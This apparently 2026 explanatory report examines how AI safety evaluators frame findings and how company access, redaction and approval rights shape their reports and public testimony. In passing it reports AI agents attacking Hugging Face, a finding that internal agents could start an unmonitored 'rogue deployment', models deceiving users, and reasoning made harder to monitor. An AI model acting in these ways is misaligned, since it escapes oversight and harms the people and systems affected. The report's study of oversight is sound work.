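There was a good reason to consider the second title. The slowdown was uncertain, and the smallest effect consistent with the data was close to zero, but the programmers' predictions were wrong by a wide margin whatever the exact figure. METR also suspected that the slowdown might not apply to other kinds of work or to future models.

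But the second title also suited METR's beliefs. Many of its researchers thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that humanity wasn't ready. A few months earlier, METR had published research showing a rapid rise in the length of tasks AI could complete. A headline about AI slowing people down seemed to conflict with that work. METR itself wrote that playing down the slowdown would mislead people if METR was overestimating AI's abilities.

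METR chose the third title, "Early-2025 AI Slows Down Experienced Open-Source Developers", for its chart. In the subtitle, it gave the number of programmers and tasks and described the projects, so readers could see where the result might not apply. METR credited its independence for letting it publish a finding in tension with its earlier work. This is METR's own account, so outsiders can't know whether it left out other motives, but a group eager for alarming headlines would have wanted a different choice.

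Specifying "early-2025 AI" kept the first study's finding accurate as the tools changed, whereas anyone who remembered only "AI slows down developers" would have been out of date within a year. In February 2026 METR reported on a larger follow-up with newer AI tools. Programmers who had taken part in the first study finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the data were consistent with anything from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. New recruits were about 4 per cent faster, with a range from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR warned that the true benefit was probably larger, because some programmers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and it decided to redesign the experiment.

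### Telling careful framing from softening

An expert who adds "in this setting" to a finding because she doubts that the result applies elsewhere is reporting her real view, and the words can keep readers from drawing a false conclusion. If she privately thinks the result applies everywhere, she is softening the finding, which can protect a company from a true conclusion. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which she is doing.

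METR's earlier work gives some reason to doubt that it would have put "early-2025" and "experienced" in the study's title if it had found that AI made programmers 19 per cent faster instead of slower. When METR published its research on the length of tasks that AI could complete, many readers thought it applied to all tasks, although METR had tested mainly software tasks that a computer could score. METR later wished it had been clearer about this in places such as its blog post. The more alarming result therefore got the weaker caveats, but METR says that this experience taught it to be more careful, which would explain the difference without any bias.

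Evaluators can also check whether a reader could learn the finding from the summary alone. "Developers Overestimate Speedup" would have been true, but someone who read only that title could have thought AI saved a little time. The title METR used gave the direction of the effect and then its limits. An evaluator that writes "the model sometimes deceived users, in 12 of 200 conversations designed to provoke it" also adds a limit without hiding the result.

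METR's reviews of an Anthropic risk report show why changes in tone need checking against changes in fact. In its review of the report as it stood on 27 April 2026, METR had a "significant issue" with how Anthropic presented its evidence. Anthropic had asked its staff about AI's effect on their work and counted missing answers as "no" when it summarised the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) replaced that complaint with a statement that METR had no issues with the presentation.

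METR's updated review took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. A reader who compared only these two sentences would miss this and might conclude that Anthropic had talked METR into a milder verdict. METR published both versions and explained the differences. Both versions also included a more important criticism, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely. The weakness in METR's approach is that it gave credit for changes Anthropic had not yet made, which would have misled readers if the company had changed its mind.

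### Do safety groups mute their warnings?

Some of the strongest accusations that experts soften their public statements come from people who think AI could kill everyone. In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted to halt development of the most powerful AI but publicly asked only for milder measures so that politicians would take them seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, even when each statement was literally true, because it predictably misled others.

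Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, a company's promise to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. METR had helped develop the idea. Leahy and Alfour said politicians and others had used support for such policies to dismiss calls for a halt as extreme.

The mechanism they describe could work even if nobody tells a direct lie. Suppose ten experts all want a halt, but each thinks the others will find that unreasonable and asks for better testing instead. A minister who consults them hears ten requests for testing. She concludes that hardly any experts want a halt, and the next expert she meets has more reason to keep quiet. Each expert chose sensibly given what they expected the others to say, much like the good adviser in Morris's model who hides a warning to protect her reputation.

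Supporters of responsible scaling did state their wider views in public. Paul Christiano, whose organisation then housed METR's team, wrote that same month that a lasting, well-enforced global pause could reduce the risk significantly further, but governments seemed unlikely to adopt one without clearer evidence of danger. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause, but he was less sure about a pause by only some countries or companies. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president.

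These statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that the best-known supporters were hiding their beliefs. Leahy and Alfour could still answer that a long essay for specialists doesn't inform a minister, who may hear only about the milder proposal. An expert can avoid this problem by giving both views together: "I would prefer a global halt, but I support this testing bill because it could pass." She can support a bill she considers inadequate without softening her view, but she would be softening it if she told the minister, without believing it, that the bill would make AI safe.

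Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, made a related argument in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thought that experts who mention extinction apologetically teach listeners that the idea is embarrassing, and that experts often get a serious hearing when they present it as a plain and sensible concern. He said that officials had responded well when he spoke to them bluntly, and cited praise for his forthcoming book from people with careers in national security.

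Soares's evidence is thin, since officials who found him unconvincing may have been too polite to say so, and publishers don't print refusals to endorse a book. He also assumes that most people who sound milder are holding back, but many may be less worried than he is. Among the concerned participants in the forecasting study by Rosenberg and colleagues, final estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe ranged from 2.4 to 55 per cent. Someone at the bottom of that range would be overstating her view if she spoke as Soares does.

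METR gives a different reason for restraint. In its note on communication, it accepts that approaches closer to advocacy may have a place, but says it generally puts accuracy and rigour first, even when this reduces its influence. It also tries to avoid tests that would provoke strong emotions without meaning much. This caution about evidence doesn't conflict with Soares's wish for people to state the beliefs they already hold. The two would conflict only if METR's staff had reached an alarming overall conclusion and the organisation left it out of its reports because it couldn't prove it.

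A small experiment could test Soares's claim about audiences. Researchers could send legislative staff the same briefing in two versions, one that states the author's estimate of extinction risk plainly and one that hints at it, then ask the staff how credible they found the author and whether they wanted a meeting. If the plain version did as well, experts who mute their warnings to keep their influence would be giving up honesty without protecting that influence.

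### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Laws govern who may audit a company's accounts, but AI developers have mostly made their own arrangements for outside evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, joining other companies in a voluntary pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord. Both companies chose their own evaluators, and experts in a Reuters report carried by NDTV raised this as a concern about independence.

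California's law on advanced AI, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors and, when they release a new model, to say how far the assessors were involved, but it doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026, though developers would have hired the auditors themselves. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, by setting out situations in which developers need an independent assessment.

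Auditors can remain just as dependent on AI developers when the law requires developers to hire them. Suppose a law requires five developers to commission a yearly audit, and three firms are qualified to do it. Each developer can find out which firm is the least demanding and hire it. More audits would take place, but the strictest firm might go out of business. Companies in Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors in this way, and the auditors filed false reports until researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central pool.

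Koivula and Tlaie propose a similar pool for AI. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. They estimate this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million a year from each company. They also want assessors who work with a single company to rotate after a set period, and they want a protected channel for reporting interference.

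The pool would remove an evaluator's fear of losing a fee, but developers could still try to influence the pool through its rules. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding, and that companies help define who qualifies as an assessor. If that definition favoured evaluators who had worked smoothly with developers, a critical newcomer might never get an assignment.

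Access would also remain a problem. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors need enough access to do their work. But if the fund chose an evaluator that a developer disliked, the developer could refuse access unless a law or binding contract required it.

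## What evaluators may publish about AI companies

An AI company can influence an evaluator's report without paying for it, because the company decides what the evaluator sees and often which details the public may read. METR took no payment for its May 2026 Frontier Risk Report, but couldn't have written it if several AI companies hadn't given it access to their unreleased models.

For its *Progress Report* (2026), METR used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with private information such as how the companies used AI themselves. It concluded that AI agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run on their own without people's knowledge.

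METR probably wouldn't have published this if it only wanted to please its hosts. Still, it stated the conclusion about AI companies in general, which harms each company less than a warning about that company alone. METR may have used general wording simply because it found much the same thing at all four companies.

The results of any joint report also depend on which companies stay in it. Suppose six companies agree to a study on the condition that any of them can withdraw before publication without anyone mentioning it. If the two with the worst results withdraw, the report on the other four could be accurate and still make the industry look safer than it is. Evaluators could prevent this by naming every company that agreed to take part.

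Leaving out claims can also make a report too favourable to the company, even if the evaluator has a good reason for each omission. She may sensibly drop an unflattering claim if the company disputes it and she can't publish the evidence, but the flattering claims all stay in if nobody disputes them.

### How access can change a report

Suppose a company's staff ignore a third of the warnings that its monitoring software raises about AI agents, and an evaluator wants to know whether staff look into these warnings. The company's control over access could affect the evaluator's report in five ways.

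| Term of access | What the company does | What the public reads |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Lets her test the software but not study how staff respond | "The software raises warnings reliably." |
| Choice of staff | Offers interviews with its three most diligent engineers | "The engineers we interviewed look into every warning." |
| Redaction | Removes the share of warnings that staff ignore | "Staff do not look into some warnings." |
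| Approval to publish | Withholds approval until it has fixed the problem | Nothing for six months |
| Future access | Invites back only the evaluators it gets on with | "Staff could look into warnings more consistently." |

The evaluator softens only the last sentence in the table, where she knows the true figure and chooses milder words. In the first two rows, she never learns about the ignored warnings, so she would sincerely deny that the company had influenced her conclusions and would pass any test of her honesty.

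The hope of future access is the hardest of these pressures to observe, since it can influence evaluators without a threat. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, as saying of evaluators' access that "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

METR relies heavily on companies' cooperation. Its website lists 22 risk assessments and reviews from March 2023 to September 2026, and labels 19 of them as partnerships with a company. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can therefore study some models without permission, but those are rarely the ones people most want it to assess.

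### Company review before publication

AI companies often read an evaluator's report before the public does. METR (2025) described one such review after it advised OpenAI on tests of gpt-oss, a model OpenAI released for anyone to download. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but METR did make one material edit. It had compared OpenAI's published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice on setting clear risk thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison.

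Companies have good reason to keep drafts private, since people write more freely if they know nobody will quote their first attempt. But the edit, which readers knew about only because METR disclosed it, removed METR's evidence of what its advice had changed. OpenAI published its own account of which recommendations it had followed and why, so readers had to rely on the company instead of its evaluator on this point.

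OpenAI had more formal control over METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post (METR, 2026). In return, METR received sensitive material, including the model's raw chain of thought and a version that METR called "railfree".

The power to approve a report is stronger than the power to redact it, because a company can stop the whole report by refusing approval. The involvement of communications staff also gives readers more reason to wonder about the tone, because these staff usually look after a company's image, while lawyers can check a report for trade secrets. METR's note shows that OpenAI could have kept a finding from readers, but not that it changed any.

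A report with no redactions can still rest on evidence that the public can't see. In its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but Anthropic's argument relied heavily on private material, including its internal research tests and staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

### The Hugging Face investigation

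METR and Redwood Research had less orderly access when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters reported that they spent six days there over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If they had kept to the original plan, they would have reached their conclusions without that set.

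OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the visits, and the researchers praised the access it eventually gave them. But six days was too short for people to read everything, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. They said these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (quoted in Mother Jones). A company can thus limit what an evaluator learns by allowing little time, even if it hands over a great deal of material.

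OpenAI also redacted nonpublic information from the report. METR and Redwood stood by their findings. They said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

Changes in emphasis and tone are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI knows its own systems, so its feedback may have corrected misunderstandings. But a writer can soften a report without deleting anything, for example by moving the worst finding from the first page to the twentieth. Publishing the first draft of the Hugging Face report, with only the secret details blacked out, would let readers compare it with the final version, as Reuters did with Google's paper in 2020.

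METR and Redwood admitted that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report reflected the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. This is unusually direct evidence that the prospect of future access can affect a safety report. It doesn't show how large the effect was, or whether it made any sentence milder than the researchers' own view.

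Evaluators' concern about being invited back could serve the public. Suppose a blunt report reveals ten important facts but leaves a 50 per cent chance that the company will invite the evaluators back after its next incident, while a gentler report reveals nine and leaves a 90 per cent chance. If a second report would reveal as many facts as the first, the blunt approach reveals an average of 15 facts over the two incidents and the gentler approach 17.1.

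The answer depends on how likely a company is to invite an evaluator back after a blunt report, and evaluators can only guess at that. If the chance were 80 per cent, bluntness would reveal 18 facts and be the better choice. An evaluator who likes her hosts, or who dislikes conflict, could easily overestimate the danger of offending them. Evaluators can also make the same argument for restraint after every incident, so they may never publish a blunt report.

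Recent events suggest that companies don't always punish criticism by withdrawing access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after the Hugging Face report. Anthropic gave METR its deepest access in October, five months after METR published its criticism of the company's February risk report. But both companies had by then publicly promised to admit embedded evaluators, so it would have been awkward to refuse the best-known one. METR's earlier restraint may also have helped it get invited back.

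### The terms agreed since July

METR published its thoughts on such investigations in July 2026, including what access they might need and how researchers should share the results, according to its *Updates* page. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But the companies and evaluators were still negotiating over publication in October. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed.

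Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, only following its standard practice of redacting confidential information. Reuters' sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies changed their positions, but later agreements show the terms they settled on.

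The first column below covers the Hugging Face investigation. The second covers a separate pilot in which METR and Redwood tested how OpenAI monitors its AI agents.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July to August | Anthropic's three tiers, October | OpenAI's four agreements, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Transcripts of agents' activity and visits to OpenAI | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A narrow question in tier 1; roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see in tier 3 | Selected models and records, different for each evaluator |
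| Length | Six days | Three weeks | None reported | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Redaction | OpenAI redacted nonpublic information | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Anthropic can redact in tiers 2 and 3, narrowly in METR's case | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| Right to disclose redactions | METR and Redwood discussed them in public | No independent right | Evaluators in tiers 2 and 3 can challenge them in public | Apollo and Transluce can say how they affected the conclusions |
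| Company veto | None reported | None reported, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Tier 1 evaluators need approval; tiers 2 and 3 don't | None over conclusions for Apollo; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The monitoring pilot had the most restrictive publication terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and someone from OpenAI accompanied them on site, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a summary.

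OpenAI had a good reason to keep the full report private, since it described weaknesses that someone could exploit. That reason hardly explains why METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions. A sentence like "OpenAI removed two passages from this summary" would give an attacker almost no help, but it would show readers that the summary is incomplete. Because the evaluators had no right to publish such a sentence, readers can't tell from their silence whether OpenAI removed anything.

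In the summary, METR and Redwood still reported that they had found flaws and hadn't verified OpenAI's claim to have fixed those affecting its production safeguards. They also said they expected more openness in future evaluations, and the autumn agreements did allow more.

METR is so far the only evaluator in Anthropic's top tier. Its six staff there have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. If METR thinks a redaction is wrong, it can say so without revealing what Anthropic withheld.

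SecureBio, which is in the bottom tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic has said that after this review it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights.

A company can reasonably start cautiously with a partner it doesn't know well. But this arrangement gives SecureBio an obvious reason to be agreeable, because Anthropic will decide whether to promote it after reading its verdict. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by announcing beforehand what would earn a promotion, such as keeping information secure and finishing on time, and by stating that SecureBio's conclusions won't affect the decision.

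Transluce faces a similar incentive at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, beginning in early December 2026, on how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be negotiating access for the second assessment while it writes its report on the first.

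Transluce has also secured some useful protections. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access during the pilot, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public can't read the complete findings, but committee members can compare them with the published version.

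The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. Suppose Transluce found that OpenAI's tests caught deception in nine out of ten cases with a released model, but only five out of ten with an unreleased one. It could publish only the first result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. If so, the ban hides results about the models for which outside scrutiny is most valuable.

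### What OpenAI's employees tell Apollo

Apollo Research's agreement, which Zvi quotes, has a special rule for information from conversations with OpenAI staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped reading a certain kind of warning in March. Apollo can publish this if it establishes the fact independently, for example from the team's records. Otherwise it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, called an "attestation". If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

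There are sound reasons for such a rule. An engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, so a formal statement gives readers firmer evidence than an informal remark. It also makes the company answerable for the claim. If OpenAI confirmed something that later proved false, it couldn't blame a misunderstanding in a casual conversation.

The rule can still bias the published evidence. Suppose employees tell Apollo 20 things that it can't check elsewhere, 12 reassuring and 8 worrying. If OpenAI confirms all 12 reassuring statements but only 4 of the worrying ones, Apollo can publish 16 statements. Of these, 75 per cent are reassuring, compared with 60 per cent of what Apollo heard.

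Apollo could add that OpenAI had declined four attestations. A suspicious reader might guess that all four would have revealed bad news, but OpenAI could also have declined them to protect trade secrets. Readers would learn more if Apollo could state the subject of each refusal, such as "whether staff read every warning".

The rule may also discourage employees from talking. To ask for an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI selects them, so managers could often guess who had said what. Employees have reason to worry about this after the October dismissals.

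Apollo has to inform OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. This applies even if the employee approaches Apollo herself. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. That would help Apollo reach an expert it had overlooked, but it wouldn't help an employee who wants to report a problem without her managers knowing.

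On 14 October, a month before OpenAI announced these terms, METR proposed private interviews with staff. An evaluator conducting them might give too much weight to one unhappy employee, but she could reduce that risk by treating what she hears as a lead to check against records. Apollo's rule already encourages something close to this.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Critics say the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

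Zvi welcomed the agreements and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. But he objected that the pilots were short and that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An evaluator can find that a model behaves well without learning whether bad behavior would have led the company to delay the release.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, accused the company of trying to "quietly walk back" what he called an awkward overpromise. Korbak has a personal dispute with OpenAI. Mother Jones, which was similarly critical, disclosed that its parent organisation is suing the company over copyright. But the main point does not depend on either source, because Transluce, which signed one of the agreements, wrote that its own access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access.

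METR's agreement is also narrower than METR had asked for. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had planned a broad survey of misalignment. Instead, METR will first study a single training run, OpenAI's largest to use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

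Studying the largest run is more informative than studying one picked at random, since it probably involves some of OpenAI's most capable models. But METR will have little to say about problems elsewhere. If METR reports finding no serious misbehaviour, that conclusion will apply only to the run it studied.

Goodfire's role resembles consulting more than auditing. It will study models during training, and ITPro reported that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings. Zvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire evidently values its independence, but the possibility of another offer could still make it reluctant to offend OpenAI.

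Apollo's position changed between September and November. On 29 September it wrote that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access". Seven weeks later it announced a pilot with OpenAI under "scoped rules of access". OpenAI will provide relevant code, training records and partly trained models, but only for the claims, models and periods the two organisations have agreed on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

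People often accept less than they asked for, and Apollo described the pilot as a first step towards broader rights, so accepting it doesn't necessarily mean that Apollo lowered its standards to gain access. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 30 September 2026) had also warned that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings.

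Apollo's agreement gives it what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Its two planned reports will therefore be a good test of whether it softens its conclusions. If Apollo sees too few records to tell whether a model tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards, it is free to say so. If it privately believed this but wrote only that it had found no evidence of such attempts, it would be softening its conclusion.

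### Trade secrets, security and missing standards

The companies worry most that evaluators will learn something valuable and take it to a rival. This is a real possibility, especially because METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Negotiators have discussed barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, and having the company's own employees observe the embedded teams.

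Both measures have drawbacks. Few people have the skills to do this work, so banning evaluators from working at two companies would make evaluations harder to staff. An observer might keep evaluators from copying secrets but also deter engineers from mentioning problems.

The same information can be both a trade secret and safety evidence. If the disputed report about Astra's hidden reasoning was right, rivals would want to know how the technique worked, and the public would have an interest in knowing that it had made the model harder to monitor. An evaluator could often inform the public and still protect the secret by reporting that the model was harder to monitor without explaining the technique. This would be more difficult if rivals could work out the technique from a description of its effects.

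A company preparing to sell shares to the public has another reason to want secrecy, since bad news could lower the price. Outsiders can't see the motive behind a particular redaction, but they can check whether the terms let evaluators disclose that they removed something. A company that only wants to protect its secrets has little reason to forbid this, but one that wants to hide bad findings does. Anthropic's upper tiers and OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce allow such disclosure, which counts in the companies' favour.

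Security is a separate concern, because an evaluator might leak information unintentionally. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. OpenAI can fairly cite these incidents to justify making evaluators use its devices on its premises, but not to justify choosing which employees they may interview there.

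OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and help establish good practice. Its claim about standards is largely true. The White House Accord doesn't specify how companies should conduct independent evaluations, and AEF-1 covers outside evaluations more generally. SecureBio has adopted practices that go beyond AEF-1, and Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

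OpenAI had no agreed standard to follow, but it did have proposals to draw on. These included the plans from Apollo and METR and a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, which asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The lack of a standard might explain why OpenAI started with small pilots, but it doesn't explain why the company offered less in November than Altman had promised in September.

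Someone also has to settle disputes about what counts as confidential. At OpenAI, Transluce can appeal a redaction to the company's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. That committee is part of the foundation's board, so it isn't neutral, although Transluce calls it independent. A regulator, or a lawyer both sides had chosen in advance, could instead read the disputed passage in private and decide whether it revealed a trade secret. That would protect OpenAI's real secrets without making Transluce ask people inside OpenAI's structure for permission to publish a finding they might dislike.

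## Testimony to legislatures, courts and expert panels

Even if an AI company limits what an evaluator publishes, it can't choose the questions a legislator or judge asks her. Legislatures, courts and scientific panels also make experts disclose some of their interests, but they differ greatly in which interests they ask about and how hard they test an expert's answers.

| Setting | What the expert must disclose | How others test what she says |
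|---|---|---|
| Committee of the US House of Representatives | Government money, and senior posts at organisations with an interest in the subject | Members question her for a few minutes each |
| US federal civil court | Her pay for the case, her recent testimony and the basis of each opinion | A judge screens her methods, and the other side's lawyer cross-examines her |
| United Nations scientific panel on AI | Financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest | Other members debate the wording of a joint report |

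### What the House asks about money

The House's "Truth in Testimony" rule requires disclosures from witnesses who don't speak for a government. Under the current version, as quoted in a form from the House Science Committee Democrats, each witness must submit a CV and disclose whether she is a fiduciary, such as a director, of any organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject. She must also list any federal grants or contracts, and any money from a foreign government, that she or the organisation she represents received in the past 36 months for work related to the hearing.

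The rule doesn't require witnesses to disclose money from companies or private donors. Suppose a university researcher testifies about AI risk. She has a $20,000 federal grant for testing models, earns $50,000 a year advising OpenAI, and runs a laboratory on $2 million from a foundation worried about AI. She would have to disclose only the federal grant, unless her role at OpenAI made her a fiduciary. The rule addresses concerns about public spending and foreign influence, but most of the money that might sway an AI expert comes from companies and philanthropists.

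Many witnesses used to avoid the rule by declaring that they spoke for themselves, not their employers, according to Sludge's *Rules Package Closes Witness Conflicts Loophole* (2021). The House added the question about fiduciaries in January 2021 to close this gap. However, a researcher with $2 million of Anthropic shares but no senior post would still have nothing to declare.

Committees rely on witnesses to decide which payments are relevant. At a May 2019 hearing on China's influence in Europe, three of the four witnesses came from think tanks funded by European countries with an apparent interest in the subject. Only two disclosed it, the Investigative Reporting Workshop found. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, which examined an earlier version of the disclosure rule, blamed ambiguous wording and noted that each committee has to enforce the rule itself. Jim Banks, a Republican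 congressman, proposed that witnesses list all the foreign governments that fund their employers (Axios, *First look*, 2021), but that list would still have left out AI companies.

The rule doesn't bind the Senate, which has held some of the most prominent hearings on AI risk. In September 2024 a Senate subcommittee heard four people who had left posts at AI companies: Helen Toner and William Saunders from OpenAI, Margaret Mitchell from Google and David Evan Harris from Meta. Saunders said that OpenAI's security was so weak for long periods that he or hundreds of other engineers could have stolen its most advanced systems. The senators could have checked this by demanding the company's security records, but they couldn't have checked an estimate of the chance of extinction that way. No current employee sat on the panel to confirm or dispute what Saunders said.

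### Answers under oath

Lying under oath is a crime, but giving a vague or incomplete answer usually isn't. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned a businessman's perjury conviction. Asked about his personal Swiss bank accounts, he had truthfully replied that his company once had one, without mentioning that he had also had his own. The Court held that the lawyer should have asked again. An expert who testifies that AI poses "real risks" is therefore safe from prosecution whether she privately puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent or 50, and a legislator with five minutes for questions often has no time to follow up.

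The New York City Council questioned current and former employees of AI developers on 5 October 2026. The company representatives testified under oath, and three of the four companies agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI didn't attend. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked the representatives to quantify the worst-case risk. The table shows OpenAI's answer, as reported in Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, alongside statements from a former insider and an evaluator.

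| Witness | Position | On the danger of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Dwyer | OpenAI's head of policy development and operations | "I don't know"; a chance of 1, 10 or 20 per cent would be equally unacceptable |
| Jacob Coxon | Former Anthropic researcher | It is "more likely than not that humanity loses control to AI" |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of the evaluator Apollo Research | "Capabilities are outpacing alignment" |

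Hobbhahn's words come from *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), his account of a Senate hearing five days earlier, so he wasn't answering Menin.

Dwyer had good reasons to avoid a number whatever she believed. A low one would have sounded complacent and a high one reckless, and lawyers suing OpenAI could have quoted either. She may also have been telling the truth, since even specialists who have studied the question for months disagree enormously. Gioino (2026) reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that none of the four companies gave an estimate. Anthropic's witness could have mentioned that the company's chief executive had publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 per cent, though this was his personal guess and not a company estimate.

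Dwyer answered that OpenAI shouldn't train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. This is more useful than a percentage because critics can quote her if OpenAI later trains a model without publishing such a case.

Coxon had resigned the month before, so he no longer had a job at Anthropic to lose. But his public reputation rested on this warning, so retreating from it would have been awkward. Hobbhahn described a trend in the field that his organisation, Apollo, studies. His conclusion also suits Apollo, which advertises a tool for monitoring AI and was seeking deeper access to developers. All three witnesses had an interest in saying what they said, but they could all have been sincere.

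Companies can also influence testimony by choosing who gives it. Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, while OpenAI, Google and Meta sent policy staff. When council members asked about OpenAI's dismissal of researchers, Dwyer said she hadn't been involved in the decision and didn't know whether the company had fired them for sharing information, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. Her answers may all be true, but the question would have been harder for a colleague who knew more about the dismissals. Federal civil courts limit this problem in depositions, which are interviews under oath before trial, by requiring a company to prepare its representative with the information reasonably available to it.

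The council was also considering a bill that would give whistleblowers part of any fine an AI company pays for breaking the law. Suppose an engineer expects a report to cost her $90,000 in lost shares and career prospects. A 10 per cent share of a $5 million fine would pay her $500,000, so she would gain from reporting if she thought the chance of a fine was above about one in five. The reward would give her a financial interest in accusing her employer, but because it depends on a proven violation, it encourages specific, checkable claims more than general alarm.

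### The same trend in two hearings

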